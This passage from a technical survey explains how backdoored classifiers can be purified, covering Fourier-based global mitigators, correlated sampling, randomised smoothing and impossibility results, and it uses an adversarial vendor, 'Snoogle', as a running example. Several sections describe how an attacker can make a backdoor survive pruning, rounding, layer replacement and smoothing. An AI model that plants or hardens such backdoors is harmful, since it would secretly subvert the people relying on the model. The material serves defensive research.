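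An attacker can resist pruning by avoiding inactive units. One way is to add the result of the check to the output of a busy unit and subtract a copy of that unit's normal output in the next layer, so that both units are active on every application. In a ReLU network, though, the weights leaving these two units then have non-zero gradients, so fine-tuning can disrupt the subtraction, which makes the backdoor somewhat less persistent. Threshold units avoid this problem because their gradients are zero even when they are active. The tripled network also still works after losing a whole copy, since the remaining two agree and their votes add up to 0 or 2.

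Pruning by size, or deleting the smallest weights, affects a Fourier network much like noise. Removing the smallest 10% of the first-layer weights changes each inner product about as much as noise with σ = 0.023 would. For a key of length 20 with 100 non-zero entries, only a few per cent of the flip remains. Clean inputs longer than the key lose even more, as they do with noise.

Rounding, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. An 8-bit grid from −4 to 4 has steps of 1/32, and rounding to it leaves about half of the Fourier flip, while rounding to a 4-bit grid leaves almost none. A logic circuit whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 may not change at all, because those values can lie exactly on the grid.

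Rounding is predictable, unlike fresh random noise, so an attacker who knows the bank's grid can round the weights first and then build the backdoor. For the Fourier network, the attacker can adapt a sampler that Collins and colleagues use. It draws fair vectors and keeps those whose inner product with the key is close enough to a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.01, about one vector in fifty qualifies. The attacker would round each vector before testing it.

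The same approach works for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. With 10,000 input values, rounding the first layer A typically moves each entry of Az, where z is the key, by about 29 grid steps. The attacker can return an entry to exactly zero by moving about 29 of the 10,000 weights in its row by one step each. Existing proofs of undetectability do not cover weights adjusted in these ways, so the attacker might lose some secrecy. But the bank cannot rely on rounding to remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

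### Replacing a layer

Reinitialising a layer means replacing its weights with random ones and training them again. If the bank does this to the last layer, it removes a signature backdoor whose switch is in that layer. But an attacker can put the switch in an earlier layer, where a valid signature replaces the network's internal values with those of a typical approved application. The new last layer would learn to approve those values, which would restore the attacker's control.

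Replacing the Fourier network's output layer does not affect the backdoor. Drawing a new first layer removes the key entirely, but the bank must then retrain the output weights. The random ReLU network is easier to fix because training sets only a single threshold. The bank can draw a new first layer and reset the threshold by running its data through the network, which takes little computation.

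The bank cannot safely replace any layer of an obfuscated network, because the network's ordinary answers pass through the same scrambled circuit as the backdoor's check. Replacing a layer would probably destroy both. Kalavasis and colleagues do not prove that their backdoor persists when the weights change.

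## Removing every backdoor by rebuilding the function from queries

Fine-tuning, noise and pruning all act on the weights, so an attacker who expects them can build a backdoor that withstands them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues instead use mitigators, algorithms that query a suspect model and return something safe without using its weights. One mitigator uses the suspect model only to find which input patterns matter, then builds a new function from the bank's own records. They prove that this method removes every backdoor for one class of labels. Kaneko calls such a defence the natural response when the defender cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger.

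### A backdoor as a choice among accurate functions

Many functions can have a low average error on the same task. For example, a yes-or-no function of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs. If the bank tolerates errors on 0.1% of them, Snoogle can choose among more than 10^3,500 functions. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure that picks one of these low-error functions adversarially. The definition places no condition on the attacker's method, so it covers triggers, secret lists of favoured customers and attacks nobody has thought of yet.

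The defence is to replace Snoogle's choice with a harmless one. The defender sets the standard with the canonical distribution of clean models introduced earlier, which could be the output of an honest training algorithm, for example. A mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model with an error of at most ε₀,

- the total variation distance between its output and the canonical distribution is at most μ(s), and
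- its output has an error of at most ε₁, except with probability μ(s).

Here s is a security parameter that the defender can raise by using more samples and queries, and μ is a negligible function. The canonical distribution may depend on the true labels, but it must be the same for every suspect model. Otherwise a mitigator that returned each suspect model unchanged would count as secure.

The definition puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. In their 2026 lecture notes, Vafa and colleagues state it using a simulator, an algorithm that has access to the true data but not to the suspect model. For every input, the mitigator's answer must have almost the same distribution as the simulator's. The bank can therefore use the suspect model to save work without letting it influence the answers.

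### Why matching a canonical model is enough

The earlier comparison with differential privacy holds because the purified model would have been nearly the same whichever accurate model Snoogle had supplied.

But the two guarantees define "nearly the same" differently. Differential privacy limits the ratio between a result's probabilities with and without one person's data. If the logarithm of that ratio is limited to 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of some result from 50% to about 55%. A secure mitigator makes the total variation distance negligible, which means that the difference between the probabilities of any result is negligible.

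If canonical models wrongly refuse some honest applicants, the purified model will too. Purification guarantees only that Snoogle cannot add weaknesses of its own.

### What the bank must check and what it must assume

Before it starts, the bank needs on the order of 1/ε₀² labelled records to check the suspect model's accuracy, according to Goldwasser and colleagues.

The guarantee's only security assumption is that the true labels, which Snoogle does not control, have a structure that the mitigator can exploit. The bank also needs labelled records that Snoogle has not influenced.

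Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mitigator, both of which must use far fewer resources than training a new model. A global mitigator returns a clean model, so the bank no longer needs the suspect one. A local mitigator returns only a clean model's answer for one input. Local mitigation can take less work, but the bank has to keep the suspect model and query it for each new application.

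In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) show that waiting for the input can have another advantage. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct generative tasks that a defender can protect by doing extra computation after seeing the input, but not by publishing a fixed model with the same training budget. Their result concerns attackers who send manipulated inputs to honestly trained models, and does not cover backdoored models.

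### Writing a yes-or-no rule as a sum of parities

The global mitigator works on functions of n bits and relies on their Fourier expansion, which is not the same thing as the Random Fourier Features networks described earlier. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and each answer likewise. The parity of a set S of bits, written χ_S(x), is the product of the bits in S. Every function f of n bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities,

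f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S. The weights f̂(S) are called Fourier coefficients.

In a textbook treatment, O'Donnell (2021) uses the majority of three bits as an example:

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If the bits are +1, +1 and −1, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should be.

For yes-or-no functions on uniformly random inputs, a coefficient is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the share on which it disagrees. The majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight possible inputs, so the coefficient of x₁ is 75% − 25%, or ½. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of a yes-or-no function's coefficients always add up to 1, as the majority's four squares of ¼ do.

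A function is τ-heavy if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. For example, the majority of three bits is ½-heavy. By Parseval's theorem, a τ-heavy yes-or-no function has at most 1/τ² non-zero coefficients. If a suspect model of such a function has non-zero coefficients smaller than τ in absolute value, they must come from the model's errors or its backdoor.

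### Finding the large coefficients

The bank can estimate any one coefficient by averaging y·χ_S(x) over labelled records, where y is the true label. But a function of 100 bits has about 10^30 coefficients, so the bank needs a way to choose which ones to estimate. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this by querying the function. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, describe a closely related version by Kushilevitz and Mansour as an exhaustive search with good pruning.

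The search goes through the bits in order and branches on whether each belongs to S, producing a tree of partial sets. The weight of a branch is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the sets that continue it. If the weight is too small for any of those sets to have a large coefficient, the algorithm abandons the branch. Since the squared coefficients of all sets add up to 1, at most 1/γ² branches at any level can have a weight of γ² or more.

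To estimate the weight of a branch after k decisions, the algorithm draws two random inputs that share their last n − k bits but have independent first k bits. It multiplies together the model's outputs on the two inputs and each input's parity over the bits chosen so far. The average of this product over many pairs is the estimate.

If the function outputs the majority value of the first three of its 100 input bits, at most four branches survive at any level. The algorithm therefore estimates at most eight weights per bit, or 800 in all.

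Ordinary records seldom contain suitable pairs, and Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows how to find the large coefficients efficiently from random samples alone. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of one version of this problem, learning parity with noise, in which the labels give the parity of an unknown set of bits but some are wrong. Finding the set from random examples is thought to be infeasible, but it is easy with queries. The suspect model is useful to the bank because it can answer such queries.

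### The mitigator and its guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues combine this search with fresh data.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model f. With overwhelming probability, it returns a list that contains every set whose coefficient in f is at least 2τ/3 in absolute value, and no set whose coefficient is below τ/2.
2. For each set S on the list, estimate the coefficient again by averaging y·χ_S(x) over m fresh labelled records.
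3. Return the sum of the listed parities, weighted by the new estimates, and discard the suspect model. For yes-or-no answers, return the sign of the sum.

Their theorem requires inputs to be uniformly random and measures error by the average squared difference from the label. Suppose that the suspect model and some τ-heavy function both have a squared error of at most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)². For any ε₁ > ε₀, the mitigator is then secure and returns a function with a squared error of at most ε₁. The number of labelled records it needs is of the order of

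(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)),

and the number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and s.

The proof shows that Snoogle cannot influence the list. Let h be the τ-heavy function closest to the labels. Both f and h are within √ε₀ of the labels in root-mean-square distance, so they are within 2√ε₀ ≤ τ/3 of each other. By Parseval's theorem, each Fourier coefficient of f is then within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h.

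If a coefficient is at least τ in h, it is therefore at least 2τ/3 in f, so the search finds it. If a coefficient is zero in h, it is at most τ/3 in f, below the cut-off of τ/2, so the search leaves it out. The search lists exactly the parities in h, whichever accurate model Snoogle supplied.

All later steps depend only on the bank's fresh records. The canonical distribution is what the mitigator would return if it queried h instead of f. The two outputs can differ only if the search fails, which has negligible probability. The proof requires no knowledge of the backdoor's form and no cryptographic assumption.

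### A ten-bit trigger on a majority vote

Suppose a loan application consists of 100 random bits and the correct decision is the majority of the first three. Snoogle's model gives the correct decision unless ten other bits match a secret pattern, in which case it gives the opposite one. A random application matches the pattern with probability 1/1,024, so the model errs on about 0.1% of applications.

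Flipping the answer on 1/1,024 of inputs changes each coefficient by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The four coefficients of ½ shrink to about 0.499, and the backdoor creates 4,092 new coefficients, each about 0.001 in absolute value. With τ = ½, the search keeps coefficients above 0.33 and drops those below 0.25, so it returns the same four sets as it would for the model without the backdoor.

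The bank then estimates the four coefficients from its own records. With only 200 records, the typical error in each estimate is about 0.06. The rebuilt function gives a wrong answer only if the four errors add up to at least 1, which is very unlikely. Otherwise it returns the majority of the first three bits for every application. The ten secret bits no longer affect the decision, so Snoogle's trigger has no effect.

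Without the accuracy requirement, Snoogle could control which function the bank rebuilds. For example, it could supply a model that returned only the first bit. The search would then find only the parity x₁, and the bank would rebuild a function that also returned the first bit. Snoogle could equally choose the second or third bit. The accuracy test prevents this because such a model would disagree with the majority on 25% of applications, so the bank would reject it.

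### How accurate the suspect model must be

For yes-or-no labels, Goldwasser and colleagues require both the suspect model and the τ-heavy function that approximates the labels to have an error rate of at most (τ/12)². The purified model's error rate can be up to about four times this limit.

With τ = ½, the limit is 1/576, or about 0.17%. The ten-bit trigger is within this limit, but a nine-bit trigger, which affects about 0.20% of applications, exceeds it. In a test on 10,000 records, the bank would expect about 10 errors from the ten-bit backdoor and about 17 from a model at the limit. It would need more records to tell the two apart reliably. With 100,000 records, it would expect 98 and 174 errors.

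The majority of three bits is close to the best case. Any yes-or-no function other than a single parity or its opposite has at least four non-zero coefficients, so τ is at most ½. Even for a single parity, where τ = 1, the limit is only about 0.7%.

The square in (τ/12)² comes from converting error rates into squared errors, and a more direct calculation avoids it. If two yes-or-no functions differ on a fraction p of inputs, their coefficients differ by at most 2p. A suspect model and a heavy function that each have an error rate of at most ε₀ differ on at most a fraction 2ε₀ of inputs, so their coefficients differ by at most 4ε₀. The proof requires this difference to be at most τ/3, so Snoogle cannot control the list if ε₀ is at most τ/12.

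The table compares the two limits for majorities of different sizes, assuming the labels follow the majority exactly.

| Bits in the majority | Non-zero coefficients | Smallest coefficient, τ | Published limit, (τ/12)² | Direct limit, τ/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.17% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.011% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 64 | 0.063 | 0.0027% | 0.52% |
| 9 | 256 | 0.023 | 0.0004% | 0.20% |

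Even with the direct limit, the required accuracy rises quickly as the rule involves more bits. This method can't avoid some requirement of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the squared error can reach τ², an attacker can remove one of two equally large coefficients from the model, and the search then misses it.

### When rebuilding takes less work than learning

A simple majority rule doesn't show the mitigator's advantage, because the bank could easily learn it from records alone. The advantage appears for rules of logarithmic degree, whose parities each involve at most log₂ n bits. These include every rule that depends on only log₂ n of the n bits, and every decision tree that checks at most log₂ n single bits per input.

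All non-zero coefficients of such a rule are at least 2/n in absolute value, so the mitigator runs in time polynomial in n. The standard way to learn these rules from records estimates the coefficient of every set of up to log₂ n bits, which takes roughly n^(log n) time. Researchers have conjectured since the 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random examples. If so, the bank can use the suspect model to learn a rule it could not efficiently learn from records, even though Snoogle may have tampered with the model.

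With n = 1,024, the standard method has to estimate about 3 × 10^23 coefficients. The search takes far fewer operations, but it still needs on the order of 1/τ⁴, or 7 × 10^10, queries for each of 1,024 levels, which is about 7 × 10^13 in total before constant factors. The published accuracy limit would allow only one error in about 38 million applications, and the direct limit one in about 6,000. The theorem's general formula for the number of labelled records also gives about 10^13, before multiplying by the security parameter. The search therefore scales better with n than the standard method, but it is not practical for the bank at this size.

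### Uniform inputs and real labels

Names, incomes and addresses in real loan applications follow strong patterns, so a uniformly random string of bits would rarely be a plausible application. This weakens the security argument because almost all of the search's queries to the model are implausible applications, while the bank measures accuracy on real ones.

Snoogle could supply a model that is accurate on plausible applications and follows a different rule on everything else. The model would pass the accuracy test, but the search would find the parities in the other rule, so the bank would estimate coefficients for a list that Snoogle had chosen. The proof excludes this attack by requiring the accuracy test and the queries to use the same uniform distribution. Some restriction on the inputs is necessary because queries offer no general advantage over random examples when the input distribution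 can be arbitrary.

Real labels are also unlikely to be Fourier-heavy. Many lenders add up points for income, debts and payment history, and approve applicants whose total passes a cut-off. A majority is a simple version of such a score, and the table shows how quickly its smallest coefficient shrinks. Noise in the labels also makes the limit harder to meet. If 1% of past decisions were random mistakes, no function could have an error rate below 1% on those records, which is too high for every case in the table under the published limit. The tax-fraud model in Goldwasser and colleagues' motivating example is 90% accurate, so its 10% error rate exceeds even the highest direct limit, 8.3% for a single parity.

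If inputs are uniform, the bank can check afterwards whether the labels were heavy enough. The rebuilt function is a short sum of parities. If all its coefficients are at least τ and its squared error on new records is at most (τ/6)², the labels are close to a τ-heavy function, as the theorem requires. If the check fails, the bank should not rely on the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and describe their results as preliminary evidence. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) is the nearest practical work. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to study the internal representations of neural networks, and notes that estimating only the large coefficients is enough if the function's spectrum is sufficiently concentrated. Similar measurements could show whether a trained classifier has a few dominant coefficients, but heaviness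 also requires the remaining coefficients to be almost zero.

### Extending the method to other labels

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) kept the same Fourier-heavy condition for global mitigation in the final version of the work, which they presented at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. In April 2026, Vafa and colleagues still listed two basic questions as open: what mathematical structure mitigation requires, and how well it can work in practice.

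The search could be extended to patterns richer than parities. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) improves the search for quadratic patterns, in which pairs of bits can interact. This might help a bank whose labels have many small Fourier coefficients but a simple quadratic description. However, the security proof would not carry over directly. Parities are orthogonal, so a function has only one expansion in them, and the labels alone determine the list. Because quadratic patterns are not all orthogonal, the same labels may have several quadratic descriptions, and an attacker might be able to influence which one the search finds. A secure mitigator would need a way to choose among them that does not depend on the suspect model.

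## Correcting one prediction at a time

Local mitigators and similar defences protect one answer at a time and leave the suspect model unchanged. They differ mainly in whether the bank spreads its queries over all possible inputs or keeps them close to the application it wants to decide.

### Replacing one question with random ones

The idea of spreading the queries comes from work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that numbers wrap around after n − 1 as hours do on a clock. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

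C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The user asks P for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. If x + y is one of the sums that P gets wrong, asking for it directly fails every time. The indirect calculation succeeds whenever all three calls do, which happens in about 61% of rounds. The user repeats it with a new u each time and takes the majority answer. After 101 rounds, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 1%, and it falls exponentially with more rounds.

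A function is randomly self-reducible if anyone can compute its value at a chosen input from its values at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to Goldwasser and Micali, who used it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes were hard to break on average. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld later used it to correct faulty programs.

The example works because P's errors are random. An attacker could instead make P wrong on every sum whose first number is x. This affects only one in n of all sums, but P(x, +, u) would then be wrong for every u. To resist an attacker, each query must be uniformly random over the whole input space. For a linear function f modulo n, the defender can use

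f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

where r is a random input. Both x + r and r are uniformly random, although they are related to each other. If an attacker has corrupted 15% of inputs, a round fails at most 30% of the time, wherever those inputs are. A majority of 101 rounds then fails less than once in 4,000 attempts.

Vafa and colleagues describe a version for polynomials of degree d over a finite field, a number system that also wraps around. The defender draws a random line through the target input x* and queries the model at d + 1 other points on it. Along the line, the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine its value at x*. Each queried point is uniformly random, so if the model errs on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 values are correct at least two-thirds of the time.

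### Why the trick fails on bounded inputs

Incomes and ages do not wrap around. Suppose the suspect model f computes a credit score from n such numbers, and the true score is close to a linear function h. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The older method would use h(x*) = h(u) + h(x* − u) for a random input u. But x* − u is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region. For example, suppose an application has 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and x* is 0.2 in every position. Then x* − u lies inside the region only if every value of u is at most 0.2, which has a probability of about 10^−699. The bank's accuracy test does not cover inputs outside the region, so Snoogle can choose any answers for the model to give there.

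### Two uniform points on one line

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem with a method they call correlated sampling. It produces two points that lie on a straight line with x*, although each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region.

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw the line segment that starts at x*, passes through x and ends at the region's boundary. Call its length t.
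3. Draw a number v uniformly between 0 and 1, and place the second point, x′, on the segment at a distance of t·v^(1/n) from x*.

The power 1/n is needed because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 with x* at its centre. If the bank chose x′ uniformly along the segment, half of its choices would be within 0.5 of the centre, but only a fraction 2^−n of the ball's volume is that close. With n = 1,000, the correct rule places half of the choices more than 0.9993 from the centre.

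If the model is inaccurate on 1% of inputs, x and x′ each have a 1% chance of being one of them. This is true for every x*, including one that Snoogle has chosen.

### Extrapolation and a median

Along the line, h changes at a constant rate, so two values are enough to extend it back to x*. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate is

(r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).

If f matches h at both points, this estimate equals h(x*) exactly. The mitigator repeats the procedure with new pairs, discards pairs whose points are too close together, and returns the median of the remaining estimates. The median stays accurate as long as only a minority of these estimates are far off.

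The theorem requires both the model and some linear function to be within δ/20n of the true score on at least 99% of inputs. At most 32% of the remaining pairs then involve an inaccurate value. The mitigator draws 320s pairs, where s is a security parameter, and for every x* its final answer is within δ of h(x*), except with probability at most 4e^−s. With s = 20, it makes at most 12,800 queries and fails with probability below 10^−8, regardless of how many values the application has.

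The difficulty is the accuracy requirement. In high dimensions, both points are usually close to the boundary, so they are much closer to each other than to x*. If r = 0.999 and r′ = 0.998, the estimate is

999·f(x′) − 998·f(x),

and errors of 0.000005 in opposite directions grow to about 0.01. Closer pairs magnify errors even more. For n = 1,000 and a final tolerance of δ = 0.1, the model has to be accurate to 0.000005 on most inputs, and the true scores have to follow a linear rule just as closely. Real credit scores are unlikely to do so.

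The mitigator needs labelled records only for the accuracy test, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes on the order of n labelled records. With n = 1,000, a bank with several thousand trusted records could fit its own rule, so the method would help only where labels are scarce.

This guarantee is also weaker than the global mitigator's, because Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within δ of the linear score, which could decide the outcome for an applicant near the approval cut-off. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to limit this influence by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding it down to a multiple of βδ, where the bank chooses β. The total variation distance between the rounded answer and a clean one is then at most about 1/β, but the answer can be off by δ(1 + β). With β = 10 and δ = 0.1, Snoogle can change the probability of any outcome by at most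 about ten percentage points, but the error can reach 1.1, which makes the answer useless for a score between 0 and 1.

### Removing the attacker's bias

Snoogle can push the basic mitigator's answer upwards by giving the model small errors that change steadily with distance from x*, which tilts the extrapolated line. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved version uses trusted records to measure this tilt. For each record, it compares the model's answer with the true label, scales the difference as the extrapolation would, and subtracts the result from an estimate based on a different record. The remaining errors are equally likely to be positive or negative.

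The mitigator then divides the corrected estimates into groups, takes the median of each group and averages the medians. The more common method averages within each group and then takes the median of the averages, but this can fail here. If a third of the estimates are arbitrarily wrong, most groups of two or more contain at least one bad estimate, which can ruin the group's average.

The improved mitigator is unbiased, meaning that its average answer is exactly h(x*). Snoogle can affect how widely the answers vary but not their average. For sufficiently large n, the error grows from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10), a factor of n^0.9 instead of 20n. The mitigator needs about √n · ln n trusted records and twice as many queries, or about 218 records and 436 queries for n = 1,000.

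The theorem also requires the noise in the true labels to be independent of the input and symmetric around zero, with large values at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. The noise must also be tiny. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and a 10% allowance for inaccurate inputs, the noise parameter, which is comparable to a standard deviation, can be at most about 0.00004.

The smaller growth factor is still only a theoretical gain. With s records, the proof bounds the probability of exceeding the stated error by 4·exp(−(ln s)²/1,152). This bound is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until s passes about 10^17. The mitigator may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

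### Polynomial scores

If the true score is close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator draws d + 1 correlated points on a line through x*, fits a one-variable polynomial to the model's answers, and evaluates that polynomial at x*. It repeats this on many lines and again takes the median. With s lines, it needs s(d + 1) queries and no labelled records apart from those for the accuracy test. Unlike the improved linear version, it does not need benign noise, but the labels and the model must both be close to the polynomial on most inputs.

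For a final error of δ₁, the model must be accurate to

δ₁ / (4(80nd²)^d)

on all but 1/(20d) of inputs. The table shows what this means for n = 1,000 and δ₁ = 0.1.

| Degree | Queries per line | Coefficients to learn from scratch | Share of inputs that may be inaccurate | Accuracy needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,001 | 5% | 3 × 10^−7 |
| 2 | 3 | 501,501 | 2.5% | 2 × 10^−13 |
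| 3 | 4 | 167,668,501 | 1.7% | 7 × 10^−20 |

The saving over learning from scratch grows quickly with the degree, but so does the required accuracy. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which is too few for degree 3.

A better algebraic method cannot entirely remove this growth if the defender wants to recover the true polynomial. In the simplest of a family of examples from Goldwasser and colleagues, the true polynomial is either 0 or 1 − ‖x‖² on a ball of radius 1. The two differ by 1 at the centre, but by only about 0.0014 at a typical point of a 1,000-dimensional ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore accurate to about 0.001 on most inputs whichever polynomial is true, and querying it cannot show whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1. For higher degrees, the gap grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to the degree.

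These theorems also require that the bank know the region and that inputs be uniformly distributed over it. In 2023, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a corrector that works for unknown input distributions. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it requires the model to be close to a polynomial at every input, which already rules out a backdoor. Its errors can also grow exponentially faster.

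### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing keeps the queries close to the application and needs no formula connecting its label to others. The bank adds random noise to the application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and averages the scores. Other researchers had already used this method against adversarial examples when Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it as a defence against backdoors in 2022. For a model h with scores between −1 and +1, the smoothed model is

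h̃(x) = average of h(x + z), where z ~ N(0, σ²I).

They prove that, for any two inputs,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84, so the trigger can change the smoothed score by at most 1/4 if σ is at least 15.4 times the trigger's length. This holds for every model, however maliciously Snoogle designed it. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries, regardless of the number of input values.

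Preserving accuracy requires assumptions about the true scores. If they change by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are uniform over a region of finite volume, smoothing increases the average error by at most

2Lσ√d,

where d is the number of input values. The factor √d arises because noise of size σ in every value has a total length of about σ√d. With d = 10,000 and σ equal to 15.4 times the trigger's length, the noisy copies are about 1,540 trigger lengths away from the application. The true score must barely change over that distance.

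The bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on its own records. The limit on the trigger's effect holds even if the assumptions about the true scores are wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that suggest smoothing preserves accuracy for several ordinary networks.

For yes-or-no models, the bank takes a majority vote over the noisy copies. Vafa and colleagues give the distance within which the result cannot change as

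R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a share of 99% gives R ≈ 1.16, and a share of 60% gives only 0.13. The trigger for a 512-bit signature can have a length of up to 22.6. Covering that distance with a 99% share would require σ to be about 9.7, but more noise also tends to bring the vote closer to an even split.

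### How an attacker can defeat smoothing

If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that disabling such a backdoor may take so much noise that the model becomes useless even on clean inputs. Smoothing therefore works only when the bank has another way to catch larger changes to the input.

A stable answer can also be wrong. The Fourier backdoor's key reverses the classification at practically every input, including the noisy copies. The votes for a triggered application are almost exactly the reverse of the votes for the original, so the majority flips too. The formula for R still holds, because two inputs with opposite results cannot both have a safe radius of more than half the distance between them. For a key of length 20, R never exceeds 10, however much noise the bank adds.

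Smoothing works against a fragile signature. Suppose the model reads 512 signature bits from the signs of values equal to +1 or −1. Noise with σ = 0.5 flips each sign about 2.3% of the time, so all 512 bits survive in only about 8 of every million noisy copies. The backdoor then has almost no influence on the vote across those copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that the attacker can respond with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the model can recover the signature after some bits change. If the attacker stores each bit five times and the model takes the majority, the whole signature survives in about 94% of copies. This enlarges the trigger from 512 positions to 2,560. The attacker must also make the signed part of the application withstand the noise, perhaps by signing only a rough summary of it.

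The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one. In the tax-office example, the model could pass every return that resembles one from the secret list, so it would give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies. In high dimensions, this hardly affects overall accuracy. Suppose inputs are uniform over a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the attacker corrupts the answers for all inputs within 0.5 of a chosen one. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves each copy by about 0.32, so practically all the copies stay inside the corrupted region, which makes up at most about 10^−301 of the ball.

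Correlated sampling avoids this problem because each query, considered alone, is a uniformly random input. Its chance of landing in the corrupted area equals that area's share of the ball, again at most about 10^−301. To influence many queries, the attacker would have to corrupt a substantial share of all inputs, and the bank would then find the errors in its accuracy test. However, the bank needs an exact rule for computing the answer at x* from the answers at inputs far from it.

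### What images and text would require

For images, such a rule would have to derive the correct label of one photograph from the labels of others that each look like a random photograph from the same source. Drawing a straight line through the photograph doesn't work, because the other points on the line are mostly blends of images, on which the bank has not tested the model. The labels of distant photographs also don't indicate whether a particular one shows a cat.

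Text has a similar problem. A bank could query a language model on several paraphrases of a prompt, but these all keep the original meaning, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers to every prompt with that meaning. Paraphrasing is closer to smoothing than to random self-reduction. Smoothing itself requires inputs that remain meaningful after the bank adds noise. Collins and colleagues note a similar restriction on the Fourier backdoor, which assumes continuous inputs that remain meaningful inputs for the model after the attacker adds the key.

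Vafa and colleagues list as open questions whether natural language is meaningfully randomly self-reducible, and whether defenders can combine smoothing with methods that use the global structure of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for broader families of labels that have suitable rules. They also suggest using the model's weights or assumptions about its architecture, since all their mitigators only query the model.

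Erata and colleagues have automated part of the search for such rules. Their system, Bitween, evaluates a function at related random inputs and uses regression to look for an equation connecting the results. With a fixed set of ways to choose the inputs, it found randomised self-reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions. When language-model agents could propose other ways, the number rose to 64. One discovery was the first known reduction for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which many classifiers use to turn a score into a probability. If a = σ(x + r) and b = σ(r), then

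σ(x) = a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab).

With x = r = 1, a is about 0.881 and b about 0.731, and the formula correctly returns 0.731.

Bitween searches for properties of known mathematical functions and assumes that each function has a reduction of the chosen form. The rule that separates cats from dogs has no known formula. Bitween's theory also covers only uniformly distributed inputs, which photographs are not. A bank would also have to learn the reduction from trusted data, because Snoogle could influence any equation that the bank inferred from the suspect model's answers.

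## Where provable removal is impossible

The provable removal methods all assume something about the inputs and the true labels. Several negative results show that a defender cannot simply drop these assumptions. Each result rules out something specific, such as a saving in computation or a single defence that works for every function in a large class.

### Queries without a known input distribution

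A mitigator can query the suspect model on any input, while an ordinary learner has only random labelled records. Goldwasser and colleagues use a theorem Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 to show that this advantage disappears if the mitigator has to work for every input distribution.

The theorem concerns agnostic learning, in which the true labels need not follow any rule in a given class, but the learner must do almost as well as the best rule in that class. If an algorithm can do this using random records and queries, a learner without queries can imitate it.

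1. Draw a large sample S of labelled records.
2. Run A as if the inputs in S were the only ones that ever occur.
3. When A asks for a random record, pick one from S. When A queries an input in S, return its label. For any other query, make up a label.

A has to succeed on this artificial problem because its guarantee covers every distribution and every labelling. The made-up labels don't affect the error rate, since their inputs have probability zero. If S is large enough, each rule's error rate on S is within ε/2 of its error rate on new records, so a rule that does well on S also does well on new records.

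The required size of S is on the order of

(d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the allowed excess error, δ is the allowed probability of failure and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules that approve every income above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. Weighted scores over 20 numerical fields, with a cut-off, have a VC dimension of 21. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula then gives tens of thousands of records, ignoring constant factors.

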